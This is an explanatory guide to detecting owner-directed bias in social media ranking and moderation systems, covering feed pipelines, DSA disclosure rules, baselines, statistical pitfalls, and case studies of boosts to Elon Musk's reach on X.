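# Detecting owner-directed bias in AI-driven content ranking and moderation

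## What owner-directed bias is and where it can enter a feed

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) use machine-learning models to choose which posts each user sees, and in what order. Other models check posts against the platform's rules and remove or hide the ones that seem to break them. The people and companies that own the platforms control these models and have their own interests in elections, rival products and the press coverage they receive.

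Owner-directed bias occurs when a platform departs from its stated policy in a way that serves its owner's interests, because of a choice made by or for the owner. The owner may be a person, a parent company, a group of investors, or a state with power over any of them. The stated policy is whatever the platform tells the public about its ranking and moderation, in its terms, help pages, legal disclosures and published code. Outsiders rarely witness the choice, but they can measure a skew, which is any imbalance in what the platform shows or removes, whatever its cause. Most of the difficulty in detecting owner-directed bias is in showing that such a choice caused the skew.

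### How a post reaches a screen

Suppose a journalist posts an article critical of the platform's owner. A user who does not follow the journalist would never see it in a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. In an algorithmic feed, such as "For You" on X or TikTok, a model might pick it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, compared the feeds of five platforms and found that all of them use a similar sequence, in which the system selects candidate posts, ranks them, and then assembles a feed.

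Selection comes first because scoring every post for every user would take too much computation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the code X published in 2025, reports that a quick search cuts the pool to about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest are out-of-network posts, which come from accounts the user does not follow, and the journalist's article has to reach non-followers this way. In the newer system that X (2026) documents, one model turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, a second model does the same for each post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. An owner could keep the journalist out of this search or build an extra route into it for favoured accounts. The journalist's followers would still see the article, so few people would notice that it was missing from other feeds.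 To detect this, a researcher would have to compare the feeds of accounts that follow the journalist with those of accounts that do not.

A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost, linger on or report each candidate post. It bases these estimates mostly on how similar people treated similar posts, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). An owner can influence this stage through the training data. A model trained on a period when the owner's allies got extra reach may keep predicting high engagement for them after the extra reach has ended. This is probably the hardest intervention to find. X reports that it has removed every hand-written ranking feature and now relies on a version of Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. In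 a system like that, any favouritism would be spread across millions of learned numbers, so inspecting the code would not reveal who benefits.

The platform next turns these probabilities into a single score. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(report) × P(report) + …

Unwelcome actions such as reports carry negative weights. The choice of weights can reverse the order of a feed. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2020 it cut that figure to 1.5 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare, and another has 5% and 1%. If a like counts as 1, the second post wins under the old weights, by 0.35 to 0.13, and loses under the new ones, by 0.065 to 0.10. An owner whose allies were good at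 attracting reshares could help them by raising the reshare weight, and the change would look like routine tuning. Outsiders would see only a platform-wide shift on some date, and only if they were already recording what the feed showed. Facebook's weights are public because a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked them. X leaves its weights out of the code it publishes.

After scoring posts, the platform can multiply the scores of whole classes of them. With the default settings in X's 2025 code, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps about 56% of its score. A platform can also apply a multiplier to a single account, as Twitter's engineers reportedly did in February 2023 to boost the posts of Elon Musk, the platform's owner. Boosting a single account is crude and the easiest method to detect from outside, because that account's views jump overnight while those of comparable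 accounts do not.

Filters either remove a post or let it through. They remove duplicates, old posts, spam and posts by people the user has blocked, and an owner can add a list of accounts, words or web addresses to block. Researchers can easily test for a complete block, if they think to, by publishing the same text with and without the suspect link and checking where each version appears. A blocklist's name is poor evidence of its purpose. Bekavac and Mayer point to files from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" included the addresses of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Meta's reason is not in the files, and it may be unrelated to what those outlets publish.

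Finally, the system assembles the feed, spacing out authors and topics and inserting advertisements. Staff can also insert posts by hand. Leaked TikTok documents describe a practice called "heating", in which employees push a chosen video into For You feeds until it reaches a set number of views. A heated video looks like any other to viewers. An outsider might notice that a video has far more views than expected from its likes and comments, but plenty of videos have unusual numbers for innocent reasons.

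### Moderation, by model and by hand

The moderation system may also check the journalist's article, before or after ranking. For years, moderation systems have mostly used classifiers, models that learn from examples people have labelled and then estimate the probability that a new post breaks a rule. An owner can influence a classifier by deciding who labels the examples and what they count as a violation. As with ranking, outsiders can see little of this except the pattern of removals.

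Platforms have begun to use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, for moderation. By June 2026 AI did half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to raise that share by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. With a language model, staff can write the rules in ordinary English and put them in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with each post. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) explains that this lets a company change its enforcement without retraining the model. It is also the easiest way for an owner to intervene, because one sentence telling the model to go easy on certain accounts would be enough. The prompt template in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and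 recent posts, which gives the model the information it needs to treat one person differently from another.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a platform's rules are only one of several layers of instructions, and that the model applies them only where they agree with the layers above. An owner's order may therefore not take effect. A political lean in the underlying model can also affect removals without an order from anyone. Platforms seldom publish the prompts they give their models, so outsiders have to look for bias in the models' behaviour, for instance by submitting matched posts that differ only in whom they praise or attack.

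People still handle some appeals and difficult cases, and an owner can tell them what to decide. A company can also keep a list of accounts whose posts skip the usual checks. Such an exemption leaves evidence when the company leaves up an exempt account's post but removes similar posts from other accounts.

A platform can reduce the article's visibility without removing it, which users call a shadow ban when nobody tells them about it. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that each user would notice it. A 10% cut made almost no difference, but a 20% cut reduced the post's reach tenfold, because each lost reader was also a lost chance of a reshare. The exact figures depend on the simulation, but they show how a small cut can have a large effect. This suits anyone who wants to avoid attention, because followers can still find the post, and reach varies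 so much between posts that a week of low reach isn't proof of suppression. That variation also means that many users who believe they are under a shadow ban are probably wrong.

### Owner-directed bias and its look-alikes

Ranking for engagement is hard to classify. Likes, replies and viewing time bring in advertising money, so the owner gains by choosing to build a feed that maximises them. Such a feed can also produce lopsided results that nobody intended. Facebook said it introduced its 2018 weights to show people more from friends and family, but posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead. By the definition used here, this is not owner-directed bias as long as the platform says that it ranks by predicted engagement, because it is following its stated policy, even if one thinks the policy is bad. The definition also leaves outsiders with very little to check when a platform promises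 only to show "relevant" posts.

A skew that suits the owner may have an ordinary cause. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's For You feed with the chronological Following feed of the same accounts to measure amplification, meaning how much more often a kind of content appears in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The For You feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. It did not amplify left-leaning posts for left-leaning users, and it showed them 17% less often to right-leaning users. Personalisation alone cannot easily explain this, since left-leaning users presumably did not want more right-leaning posts. The result fits Musk's politics, but a model optimised for replies would produce much the same pattern if right-leaning posts attracted more replies, including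 angry ones. Data from the feeds alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Error is another rival explanation, and a growing one. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that AI systems were wrongly removing posts, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta denied any enforcement based on political affiliation and said its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. That figure is an average, so the remaining mistakes could still fall mostly on one side. Even a lopsided pattern wouldn't prove intent, because a model that processes Arabic poorly will make many mistakes on Arabic speakers' posts even if nobody intended it to. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as proof that the company knew of the errors and fixed only those that hurt its friends. Some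 employees fear that opaque systems could help the company hide contested decisions about political content, according to ipress.ua's *Це справжній хаос*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's report.

Governments also pressure platforms. In 2021 Meta removed some posts about COVID-19 and demoted others after pressure from the Biden administration. *AutoLike* (2025) cites this episode as a reason for outside audits. Meta acted deliberately, but the aim came from a government that did not control the company. If a state can routinely direct the owner, as American politicians feared China could with TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, that state counts as an owner too. The line between government pressure and owner direction is blurry because a company may give in to a government to protect its own business.

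An owner's interest can be political. In June 2025 Musk invited X's users to supply "divisive facts" for training Grok, which he described as politically incorrect but true. This shows an owner intervening in what a model learns, but not that the replies changed anyone's feed. The interest can also be commercial, and the classic case is older than social media. American Airlines built the SABRE booking system, which travel agents used to search for flights, and the airline's president, Robert Crandall, openly defended listing its own flights first. Matias, in *Uncovering Algorithms*, quotes him describing the gain in market share as the system's "competitive raison d'etre". An owner may also want to protect a reputation. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, two New York University researchers, which blocked their work on political advertising and misinformation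 on the platform. The Knight First Amendment Institute recorded this when it called for their reinstatement. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, and although it plainly had something to gain from the decision, that does not prove its motive.

### What each level of access can establish

How much an investigator can learn depends on what the platform, the law or a leak allows them to see. Anyone can read the view and like counts on public posts. With more effort, researchers can run test accounts (sock puppets) or ask real users for a record of their feeds (data donation). The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give non-public data to vetted researchers who need it to study risks to society.

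| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public counts | That an account's reach changed, and when | Who saw the posts, and whether the algorithm or the audience changed |
| Test accounts | A skew under controlled conditions | Whether real users get the same feed, and why |
| Data donation | What real people saw | Whether the volunteers are typical, and what caused the skew |
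| Non-public platform data | Reach and removals on a large scale, including hidden demotions | Whether the data are complete, and who decided |
| Source code | That a mechanism exists | Whether it runs, and how strongly it acts |
| Internal records | Who ordered a change, when, and for what stated reason | How much the change affected users, unless someone measured it |

The higher of these levels do not replace the lower ones. A researcher with the complete source code may know less about what users see than one with fifty test accounts, because the weights and switches that govern a live feed are usually kept outside the code and can change within days. Bekavac and Mayer recommend using code to suggest where a skew might arise and outside measurement to check whether it does. Neither method identifies the person who gave an instruction. Investigators need messages, change logs or testimony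 to do that, and so far they have depended heavily on leaks. Internal documents revealed both Facebook's reshare weight and TikTok's heating.

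## Turning a suspicion into a claim that can be tested

"The feed favours its owner" is too vague to test, because almost any measurement could fit it. A testable version specifies who benefits, the baseline for comparison, the period, and the published policy that the favour would breach. Suppose a platform's owner endorses a presidential candidate on 1 March. A researcher might claim that from 1 March to 30 June the algorithmic feed gave posts by 20 politicians who backed the same candidate at least 50% more exposure than posts by comparable politicians, although the platform's help pages mention no such preference. Evidence that the 20 politicians had no advantage, or had the same advantage since the previous autumn, would count against the claim.

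Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, propose that auditors working under the DSA describe a specific risk before they choose what to measure. For owner-directed bias, the beneficiary needs the most careful definition. "The right" is a poor choice in Musk's case because many things could help right-leaning posts as a whole, most of them unrelated to Musk. A short list based on public acts works better, such as the accounts an owner has endorsed, funded or replied to. One study of Musk uses accounts he replied to. The list can also include the owner's critics and competitors, with the prediction that they are disadvantaged.

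### Finding the stated policy

Platforms spread their policies across several documents. X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* says that the company ranks posts with a neural network trained on users' interactions, using signals "including, but not limited to" the accounts and topics a user follows and the posts that people in their network like. It does not mention X's owner. Another help page promises content that is "relevant, credible, and safe", and adds that X may rank a reply higher if its author subscribes to X Premium. Researchers need to know about the Premium rule because, if the owner's allies subscribe more often than other people, their replies may rank higher without any breach of policy.

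Article 27 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to set out in their terms the "main parameters" of their recommender systems. These must include at least the criteria that matter most in deciding what users see, and the reasons for their relative importance. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) interprets the duty to give reasons as implying that human reasoning must lie behind the weights, and that a correlation found by a machine would not be enough. On that reading, a platform that gave the owner's friends a large boost would have to publish a reason for it.

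Article 27's disclosure duty might not cover a small boost. The law firm Freshfields notes that the article does not require platforms to disclose every parameter, so a researcher alleging a breach would need to show that the preference was among the most significant criteria. The law does not define "most significant". *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), which examined the first DSA audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, cites earlier research in which platforms and auditors had each come up with their own interpretation. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) repeats a common complaint that a few vague sentences about parameters hardly count as transparency.

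A platform's explanation can also be clear but wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok attached the label "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Researchers should therefore treat such labels as claims to test.

Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to describe in their terms how they moderate content, including by algorithm, and to apply their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". Under the DSA's preamble, enforcement should also be non-arbitrary and non-discriminatory, and demotion and shadow banning count as ways of restricting visibility. Article 14 is therefore a natural benchmark for a claim that a platform reduced the visibility of its owner's critics. It is less suited to a claim that the platform boosted the owner's allies, since a boost does not restrict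 anyone in particular. Article 27 is probably the better benchmark for that claim.

The researcher also has to use the policy that applied at the time. TikTok rewrote all its US terms on 23 January 2026, after the transfer of its US operations, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (2026), part of a running log of such changes. The European Commission keeps a public database of platforms' terms, which is checked for changes every six hours. Its *Digital Services Terms and Conditions Database User Guide* explains how to retrieve earlier versions from a document's history. The database may not include help pages, so it is wise to save copies when a study begins.

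Ranking can also change in the middle of a study. The code that X releases doesn't include the ranking weights, but *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the company published a set in August 2026 that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. In a study running from July to September, accounts whose posts start arguments might lose reach halfway through for a reason that X had made public.

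### When the policy promises very little

Some platforms' terms give the company almost complete discretion. TikTok reserves the right to restrict any content "for any reason", according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms. In 2018 Twitter reserved the right to "refuse to distribute" any content. Read literally, such a clause would let an owner hide a rival's posts without breaching the terms. This would not be owner-directed bias in the sense used here, because that requires a departure from stated policy.

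The best response to a catch-all policy is to look for a more specific statement elsewhere. If a company tells users on a help page that it ranks posts by their interests, that statement is a fairer benchmark than a broad clause written by its lawyers. A phrase like "including, but not limited to" still lets the company use criteria it hasn't listed. A careful researcher would therefore claim that the platform uses an undisclosed criterion, and quote the policy so that readers can judge whether it allows one.

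In the EU, Article 14 applies no matter how much discretion a platform reserves in its terms. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that the article could in principle apply fundamental rights, which normally bind states, to the relationship between platforms and their users, if it is applied within European and international human rights standards. Where neither the law nor a specific promise sets a benchmark, a researcher can still report a skew that favours the owner, but shouldn't call it a breach.

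### Choosing a baseline

The usual measure of amplification is a ratio:

amplification ratio = (share of algorithmic-feed users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) defines a politician's amplification ratio as the percentage by which their reach among users with an algorithmic feed exceeds their reach among users with a chronological one. If 6% of the first group and 4% of the second saw the politician's posts, the ratio is 50%. A ratio of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means double. The researchers had unusually good data because several of them worked at Twitter. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. The researchers compared these users with a sample of 4% of the others, and counted a post as seen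 if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

Between April and August 2020, Twitter's ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied. In the UK, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. That is a gap of 64 percentage points and a relative advantage for the Conservatives of about 30% (2.76 ÷ 2.12). Canada's gap was wider, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The true effects were probably larger, because users in the chronological group still saw posts that reached them through people with ranked feeds. These results predate Musk's purchase of Twitter by two years, so a general rightward skew on X today is weak evidence that he ordered one.

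Outsiders have no such control group and must build their own baseline, usually by comparing the same account's chronological and ranked feeds. But a chronological feed favors accounts that post often. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that news outlets were far more dominant in Twitter's chronological feed than in its ranked one. A newspaper that posts 80 times a day takes up so much of a chronological feed that almost any ranking will seem to suppress it. If the newspaper is also critical of the owner, the researcher should compare it with other outlets that post as often.

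A feed used as a chronological baseline may also be ranked. Social Media Today reported Musk's announcement that Grok now ranks posts in X's Following feed, and according to NDTV, users who want the old order have to choose it from a menu. A researcher who missed this would be comparing two ranked feeds, and a boost that operated in both would largely cancel out. The new default departs from X's stated policy, because its help page describes the Following feed as reverse-chronological, but it is hard to see whom the change favours, and Musk announced it openly.

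*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used a different baseline for its test accounts on X. It compared feeds of left-leaning or right-leaning accounts with those of politically balanced ones:

ratio for an author = ((average exposure in left-leaning feeds + 1) ÷ (average exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1) × 100%

Exposure here is a weighted count of the author's appearances per 1,000 posts, and adding 1 prevents division by zero. An author with an exposure of 9 in left-leaning feeds and 4 in balanced ones scores 100%. This measure works well for detecting whether a platform treats left-leaning and right-leaning users differently. It would miss an owner who boosted a favoured account for everybody, because the account would appear equally often in every feed and score zero.

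### Rival explanations and what they predict

Once a skew has appeared against a suitable baseline, at least five explanations could account for it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement maximisation | Posts that draw similar reactions get similar exposure, whoever wrote them | A gap between accounts whose posts appeal equally to the same viewers |
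| What users post and follow | The skew also appears in chronological feeds | A gap between the two feeds of one account |
| Technical error | Failures cluster by language, format or software version, and hit the owner's friends as well as critics | Failures that affect only critics, or that staff repair only for friends |
| Outside pressure | The change follows a demand from a government or advertisers and matches what they asked for, often on several platforms at once | No sign of a demand, and no change on other platforms |
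| Owner direction | The change follows the owner's acts or interests and affects mainly the owner, allies or rivals | Equal effects on similar accounts with no link to the owner |

Ranking by engagement can produce serious skews without favouring anyone. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* sets out a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender. The finding concerns the system's design and does not depend on ByteDance gaining politically from what users saw.

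Users can also build lopsided feeds by themselves. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports an audit where test accounts that ignored Twitter's suggestions about whom to follow ended up with more uniform networks than accounts that took them. To separate the influence of follow networks from that of Twitter's content recommender, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) built pairs of test accounts from ten starting points during the 2022 US midterm elections. One account in each pair grew its network through Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions, and the other used a different method. The researchers compared each account's ranked and chronological feeds. The accounts never liked or replied to anything, so their own engagement could not explain the results. Only 18 of the 20 accounts produced complete data, a small sample.

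Timing is the most useful sign of owner direction. Engagement and following habits usually shift gradually, while an owner's order can take effect within hours of the owner losing an argument or endorsing a candidate. Timing alone is not enough, because an endorsement also attracts real public interest. The evidence is much stronger if the change affects only accounts on a list the researcher drew up beforehand, and if those accounts' posts did not become more appealing to the people who saw them.

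A specific pattern can be much stronger evidence of owner direction than a general skew. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary engagement-based feed would favour the owner's party 60% of the time, and a feed under the owner's direction would do so 90% of the time. Observing that skew multiplies the odds of owner direction by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Now suppose that a sudden jump affecting only the owner's allies would occur 1% of the time without owner direction and 30% of the time with it. Observing the jump multiplies the odds by 30.

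These tests would miss an owner who changed the ranking weights because the new weights help political allies. Every similar post would benefit equally, so the result would look just like engagement maximisation.

### Estimating the owner's effect

To allow for several explanations at once, researchers often use a regression, which estimates how exposure varies with each of several factors while holding the others constant. A simple version is:

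log(exposure) = a + b·(features) + d·(owner-linked)

In the invented election, each row of data would be one politician's post. Exposure is how often the post appeared in the sampled feeds. The features include follower count, topic, format, language and time of posting, and b describes how exposure varies with each of them. "Owner-linked" equals 1 for posts by the 20 allied politicians and 0 for the rest. The constant a sets the general level of exposure.

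The researcher wants to estimate d, the gap in exposure that remains between owner-linked posts and otherwise similar ones. Because exposure is on a logarithmic scale, e^d gives the gap as a multiple. A d of 0 means no gap, 0.41 means about 50% more exposure, 0.69 means double, and −0.69 means half. If the original claim of at least 50% more exposure is right, d should be at least 0.41. A large d does not prove that anybody intervened, because it can also reflect relevant differences that the researcher left out. For example, if the allied politicians post more videos and the feed favours video, leaving format out of the features will inflate d.

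Engagement is the main rival explanation, but adding each post's likes to the features can hide the boost the researcher is looking for. Suppose posts by both groups would typically get 10,000 views, and 2% of viewers like what they see. The platform then secretly quadruples the exposure of the owner-linked posts.

| | Comparison posts | Owner-linked posts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical views without a boost | 10,000 | 10,000 |
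| Typical views recorded | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Likes, at 2% of views | 200 | 800 |
| Views per like | 50 | 50 |

Without likes in the regression, d is log(4), or 1.39, which correctly indicates four times the exposure. Adding log(likes) reduces d to zero. Every post has 50 views per like, so log(views) = log(50) + log(likes) fits all of them exactly and leaves nothing for the owner term to explain. The regression now compares a boosted post with 800 likes to an ordinary post with 800 likes, and both had 40,000 views. A platform could cite this result in good faith as proof that its ranking merely reflects popularity.

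The mistake is to control for a consequence of the thing under study. The boost produced the extra likes, so removing the effect of likes also removes the effect of the boost. In practice, part of the boost's effect may remain, because boosted posts reach people who care less about them. If only 1.2% of a boosted post's 40,000 viewers liked it, it would have 480 likes. An ordinary post with 480 likes has 24,000 views, so the regression would show an advantage of 67% when the true one was 300%.

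The test still has to account for appeal, since the owner's allies may really be more popular. Researchers usually do this by measuring appeal before the suspected boost began, for instance by using each politician's likes per view in January and February and follower count on 28 February. This fails if the boost is older than the records, because a boosted account also gains followers. A better measure would be the share of chronological-feed users who like a post after seeing it, but outsiders can rarely obtain that data. For product rankings, researchers can instead check whether promoted items do as well with customers as the ones they displaced.

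Another approach is to keep engagement equal by design. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, AI agents running the test accounts read each post and chose how to react. Their engagement rates ranged only from 62.5% to 63.7% across the experimental groups, so differences in how much the agents engaged could not explain differences between the groups' feeds. This addresses only part of the problem, because some posts may still appeal more than others to everyone else on X.

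### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers who try enough measures will find one that shows a skew. To guard against this, they pre-register the study by depositing a dated public plan before they collect the data. The plan lists the beneficiaries, the baseline, the period, the features and the result that would count against their claim.

The Twitter study shows how much can depend on such choices. When Huszár and colleagues measured each party's combined reach, the right had an advantage in most countries. When they measured politicians individually in the US, the UK and Canada, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true, because combined reach depends on how much audiences overlap. Two politicians who each reach 10% of users together reach 20% if their audiences are separate, but only 10% if their audiences are identical. Someone who chose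 the measure after seeing the results could have headlined either one. The team's results for news outlets also depended on which organisation's ratings of political leaning they used, and they reported both versions.

Testing many accounts or topics creates a similar problem. At the conventional 5% threshold, a researcher who tests 20 unrelated topics on a neutral feed has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant skew (1 − 0.95^20). The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%. Huszár and colleagues adjusted for multiple comparisons across their seven countries. The correction only works if researchers count every test they ran, including those with no significant result, and readers can check that against a pre-registered plan.

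Comparison accounts should resemble the owner-linked ones in audience size, posting habits, subject and, on X, Premium status. They should not include the owner's rivals, because if the platform were suppressing a rival, any boost to the owner-linked accounts would look larger than it is. Even neutral accounts lose a little reach when others gain it, because a feed has limited space. If the owner has far more followers than anyone else, no account is a close match, but a researcher can run the same test on, say, 99 other very prominent accounts and see where the owner's result ranks. If it is the largest of the 100, chance is a poor explanation, though the owner may still be unusual in some other way.

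The plan should also cover a skew against the owner's known views. If a conservative owner's feed amplified left-leaning posts, that would count against the claim that the owner was tilting it to the right. It would also show how large a skew the system can produce when the owner presumably doesn't want one, which provides a baseline for judging skews that do suit the owner. The 2020 results partly served this purpose, since they showed a rightward skew while Republicans were accusing Twitter of suppressing them.

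However, an owner's interests can differ from their views. A conservative owner might help a left-wing government that is about to award a contract or decide a merger. That is a reasonable hypothesis if the researcher writes it down before looking at the data. If the researcher adds it only after finding a leftward skew, no result could contradict the theory.

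## Measuring an account's reach before and after an event

The easiest way to look for a boost to a single account requires only the public counts of views, likes and reposts, which anyone can copy from X into a spreadsheet.

Researchers should record each post's views at the same time after publication, say 48 hours, because posts keep gathering views for days. They should also collect the counts as events unfold, because people delete posts that do badly, and counting only the remaining posts makes an account look more popular than it was. Average views per post are a safer measure than total views per day, which can rise just because the account posts more.

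### Estimating the jump

An interrupted time series extends an account's earlier trend past the date of an event and measures how far the later counts depart from it. For an event on day T, a common formula is:

views on day t = start + trend × t + jump × after + bend × after × (t − T)

"After" equals 0 before day T and 1 from then on. The jump is the sudden change at T, and the bend is any change in the daily growth rate afterwards. Suppose an account averages 1 million views per post on day 0 and gains 10,000 a day, and the event happens on day 30. The trend predicts 1.3 million views for that day. If the actual average is 1.95 million, the jump is 650,000 views, or 50%. Simply comparing the 30 days before the event with the 30 days after it would show growth of about 26% even if the event had no effect.

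Anything else that happened around day 30 also ends up in the jump. A difference-in-differences estimate removes some of it by subtracting the change in a group of comparison accounts:

effect = (owner after − owner before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Here is an invented example, in average views per post:

| | Before | After | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's account | 4.0 million | 10.0 million | +6.0 million | × 2.5 |
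| Comparison accounts | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | +0.5 million | × 1.5 |

The formula gives 6.0 − 0.5, or 5.5 million extra views per post. That overstates the boost, because the same percentage growth brings a big account more views than a small one. If the owner's account had grown by 50% like the others, it would have gained 2 million views, and the formula would still have given a boost of 1.5 million. When accounts differ this much in size, dividing their growth ratios (views after the event ÷ views before) works better. Here 2.5 ÷ 1.5 is 1.67, an advantage of 67%.

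Both versions assume that without a boost, the reach of the owner's account would have followed the same trend as that of the other accounts. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the event, but not whether they would have kept matching afterward. A boost may also spill over to the comparison accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that accounts Musk had interacted with gained about four extra exposures per 1,000 users in Twitter's ranked feed, a larger gain than for any other factor in the analysis. If the comparison group includes people Musk often replies to or reposts, a boost to Musk will probably increase their reach too, making the estimate too low.

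*Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) shows why a comparison group is useful. After Musk bought the company, retweets of accounts the study classed as contentious rose by 70%, and likes by 14%. But Twitter as a whole may have been busier, so the study also looked at a comparison group, whose retweets rose by 28% and likes by 4%. Relative to the comparison group, the contentious accounts gained about 33% in retweets and 10% in likes. Even these relative gains are weak evidence about ranking, since the takeover may have made the accounts' fans more enthusiastic.

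### The boost of February 2023

A finding of no boost is reassuring only if the method would have detected a real one. Researchers can check this by testing the method on a positive control, a case in which other evidence shows that a boost took place. The best available case involves Musk and an American football game.

During the Super Bowl in February 2023, President Biden's post supporting the Philadelphia Eagles got nearly 29 million views. Musk's post supporting the same team got about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on documents and interviews with insiders, reports that roughly 80 people then worked on the problem. By Monday afternoon, Twitter had deployed code that let Musk's posts bypass the usual filters and raised their ranking score by a factor of 1,000. The code also exempted Musk from the rules that stop one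 account from flooding the feed. Staff called it a "power user multiplier", but it applied only to Musk. They later lowered the factor but kept a boost.

The public counts fit this account, though they are better evidence of a large jump at the right time than of its size. Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, had been collecting Musk's figures through Twitter's API, the interface that lets programs request data. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) reports that Musk's impressions rose by 737% in the hours when the change reportedly took effect, and that the daily figure nearly tripled. A rise of 737% is an 8.4-fold increase, far less than 1,000-fold, but the multiplier applied to a ranking score, and a post already at the top of the feed cannot rise further. The daily figure is also hard to interpret because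 Musk sent some extra posts that Monday to test the engineers' work.

Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee", according to Fortune (2023). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, he said that six months of likes and views, especially relative to his followers, showed no boost above normal levels. He added that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as main posts. Six months is a long window for detecting a change that peaked within days. The bug is a more serious alternative explanation. Comparison accounts could test it, because the bug should have helped everyone who replies a lot, whereas Platformer's sources described code that helped only Musk. Nickels reports figures only for Musk, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

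The engineers had some reason to look for a fault because, by some internal estimates, Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have. But many users had blocked or muted him, and public interest in him may simply have fallen. The week before the game, one engineer had shown Musk a Google Trends chart of declining searches for his name, and Fortune (2023) reports that Musk fired the engineer on the spot. Search interest is a useful comparison because the platform does not control it. If an account's views jump while searches for its owner stay flat, public interest becomes a weaker explanation for the jump.

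Researchers later studied the episode across several platforms, using Biden's account for comparison. They found that the change brought Musk more views and more engagement but did not make people more likely to engage with what they saw. A real surge of interest would usually raise that likelihood too, so likes per view are a useful check on any suspicious jump. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which recorded users' feeds that February, also found that Twitter amplified Musk far more than any other account.

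Public counts can reveal an enormous boost, but a modest one is much harder to distinguish from the usual variation between posts. That month some of Musk's posts got fewer than 8 million views and one got 118.4 million. Suppose that about two-thirds of an account's posts get between a third and three times its typical number of views. By a standard sample-size calculation, a researcher would need only a handful of posts on each side of the date to detect an 8.4-fold jump, but nearly 100 on each side to detect a 50% jump. The real numbers are higher because posts about the same news tend to do well or badly together.

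### Musk's reach after 13 July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump for president shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined whether X began to favour its owner's posts around that time. They compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures from 1 January to 25 October 2024. The other accounts included Jack Posobiec, Tucker Carlson and Donald Trump Jr. on the right, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris on the left.

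To find the date of any shift in a count, the researchers used a cumulative sum, which adds up the daily differences between the count and its average. This running total falls while the daily count is below average and rises while it is above, so a turning point marks a shift. For Musk's account, the turning point came at the endorsement. The table shows the reported increases after that date. Its last column divides Musk's growth by that of the other accounts, as in the invented example.

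| | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

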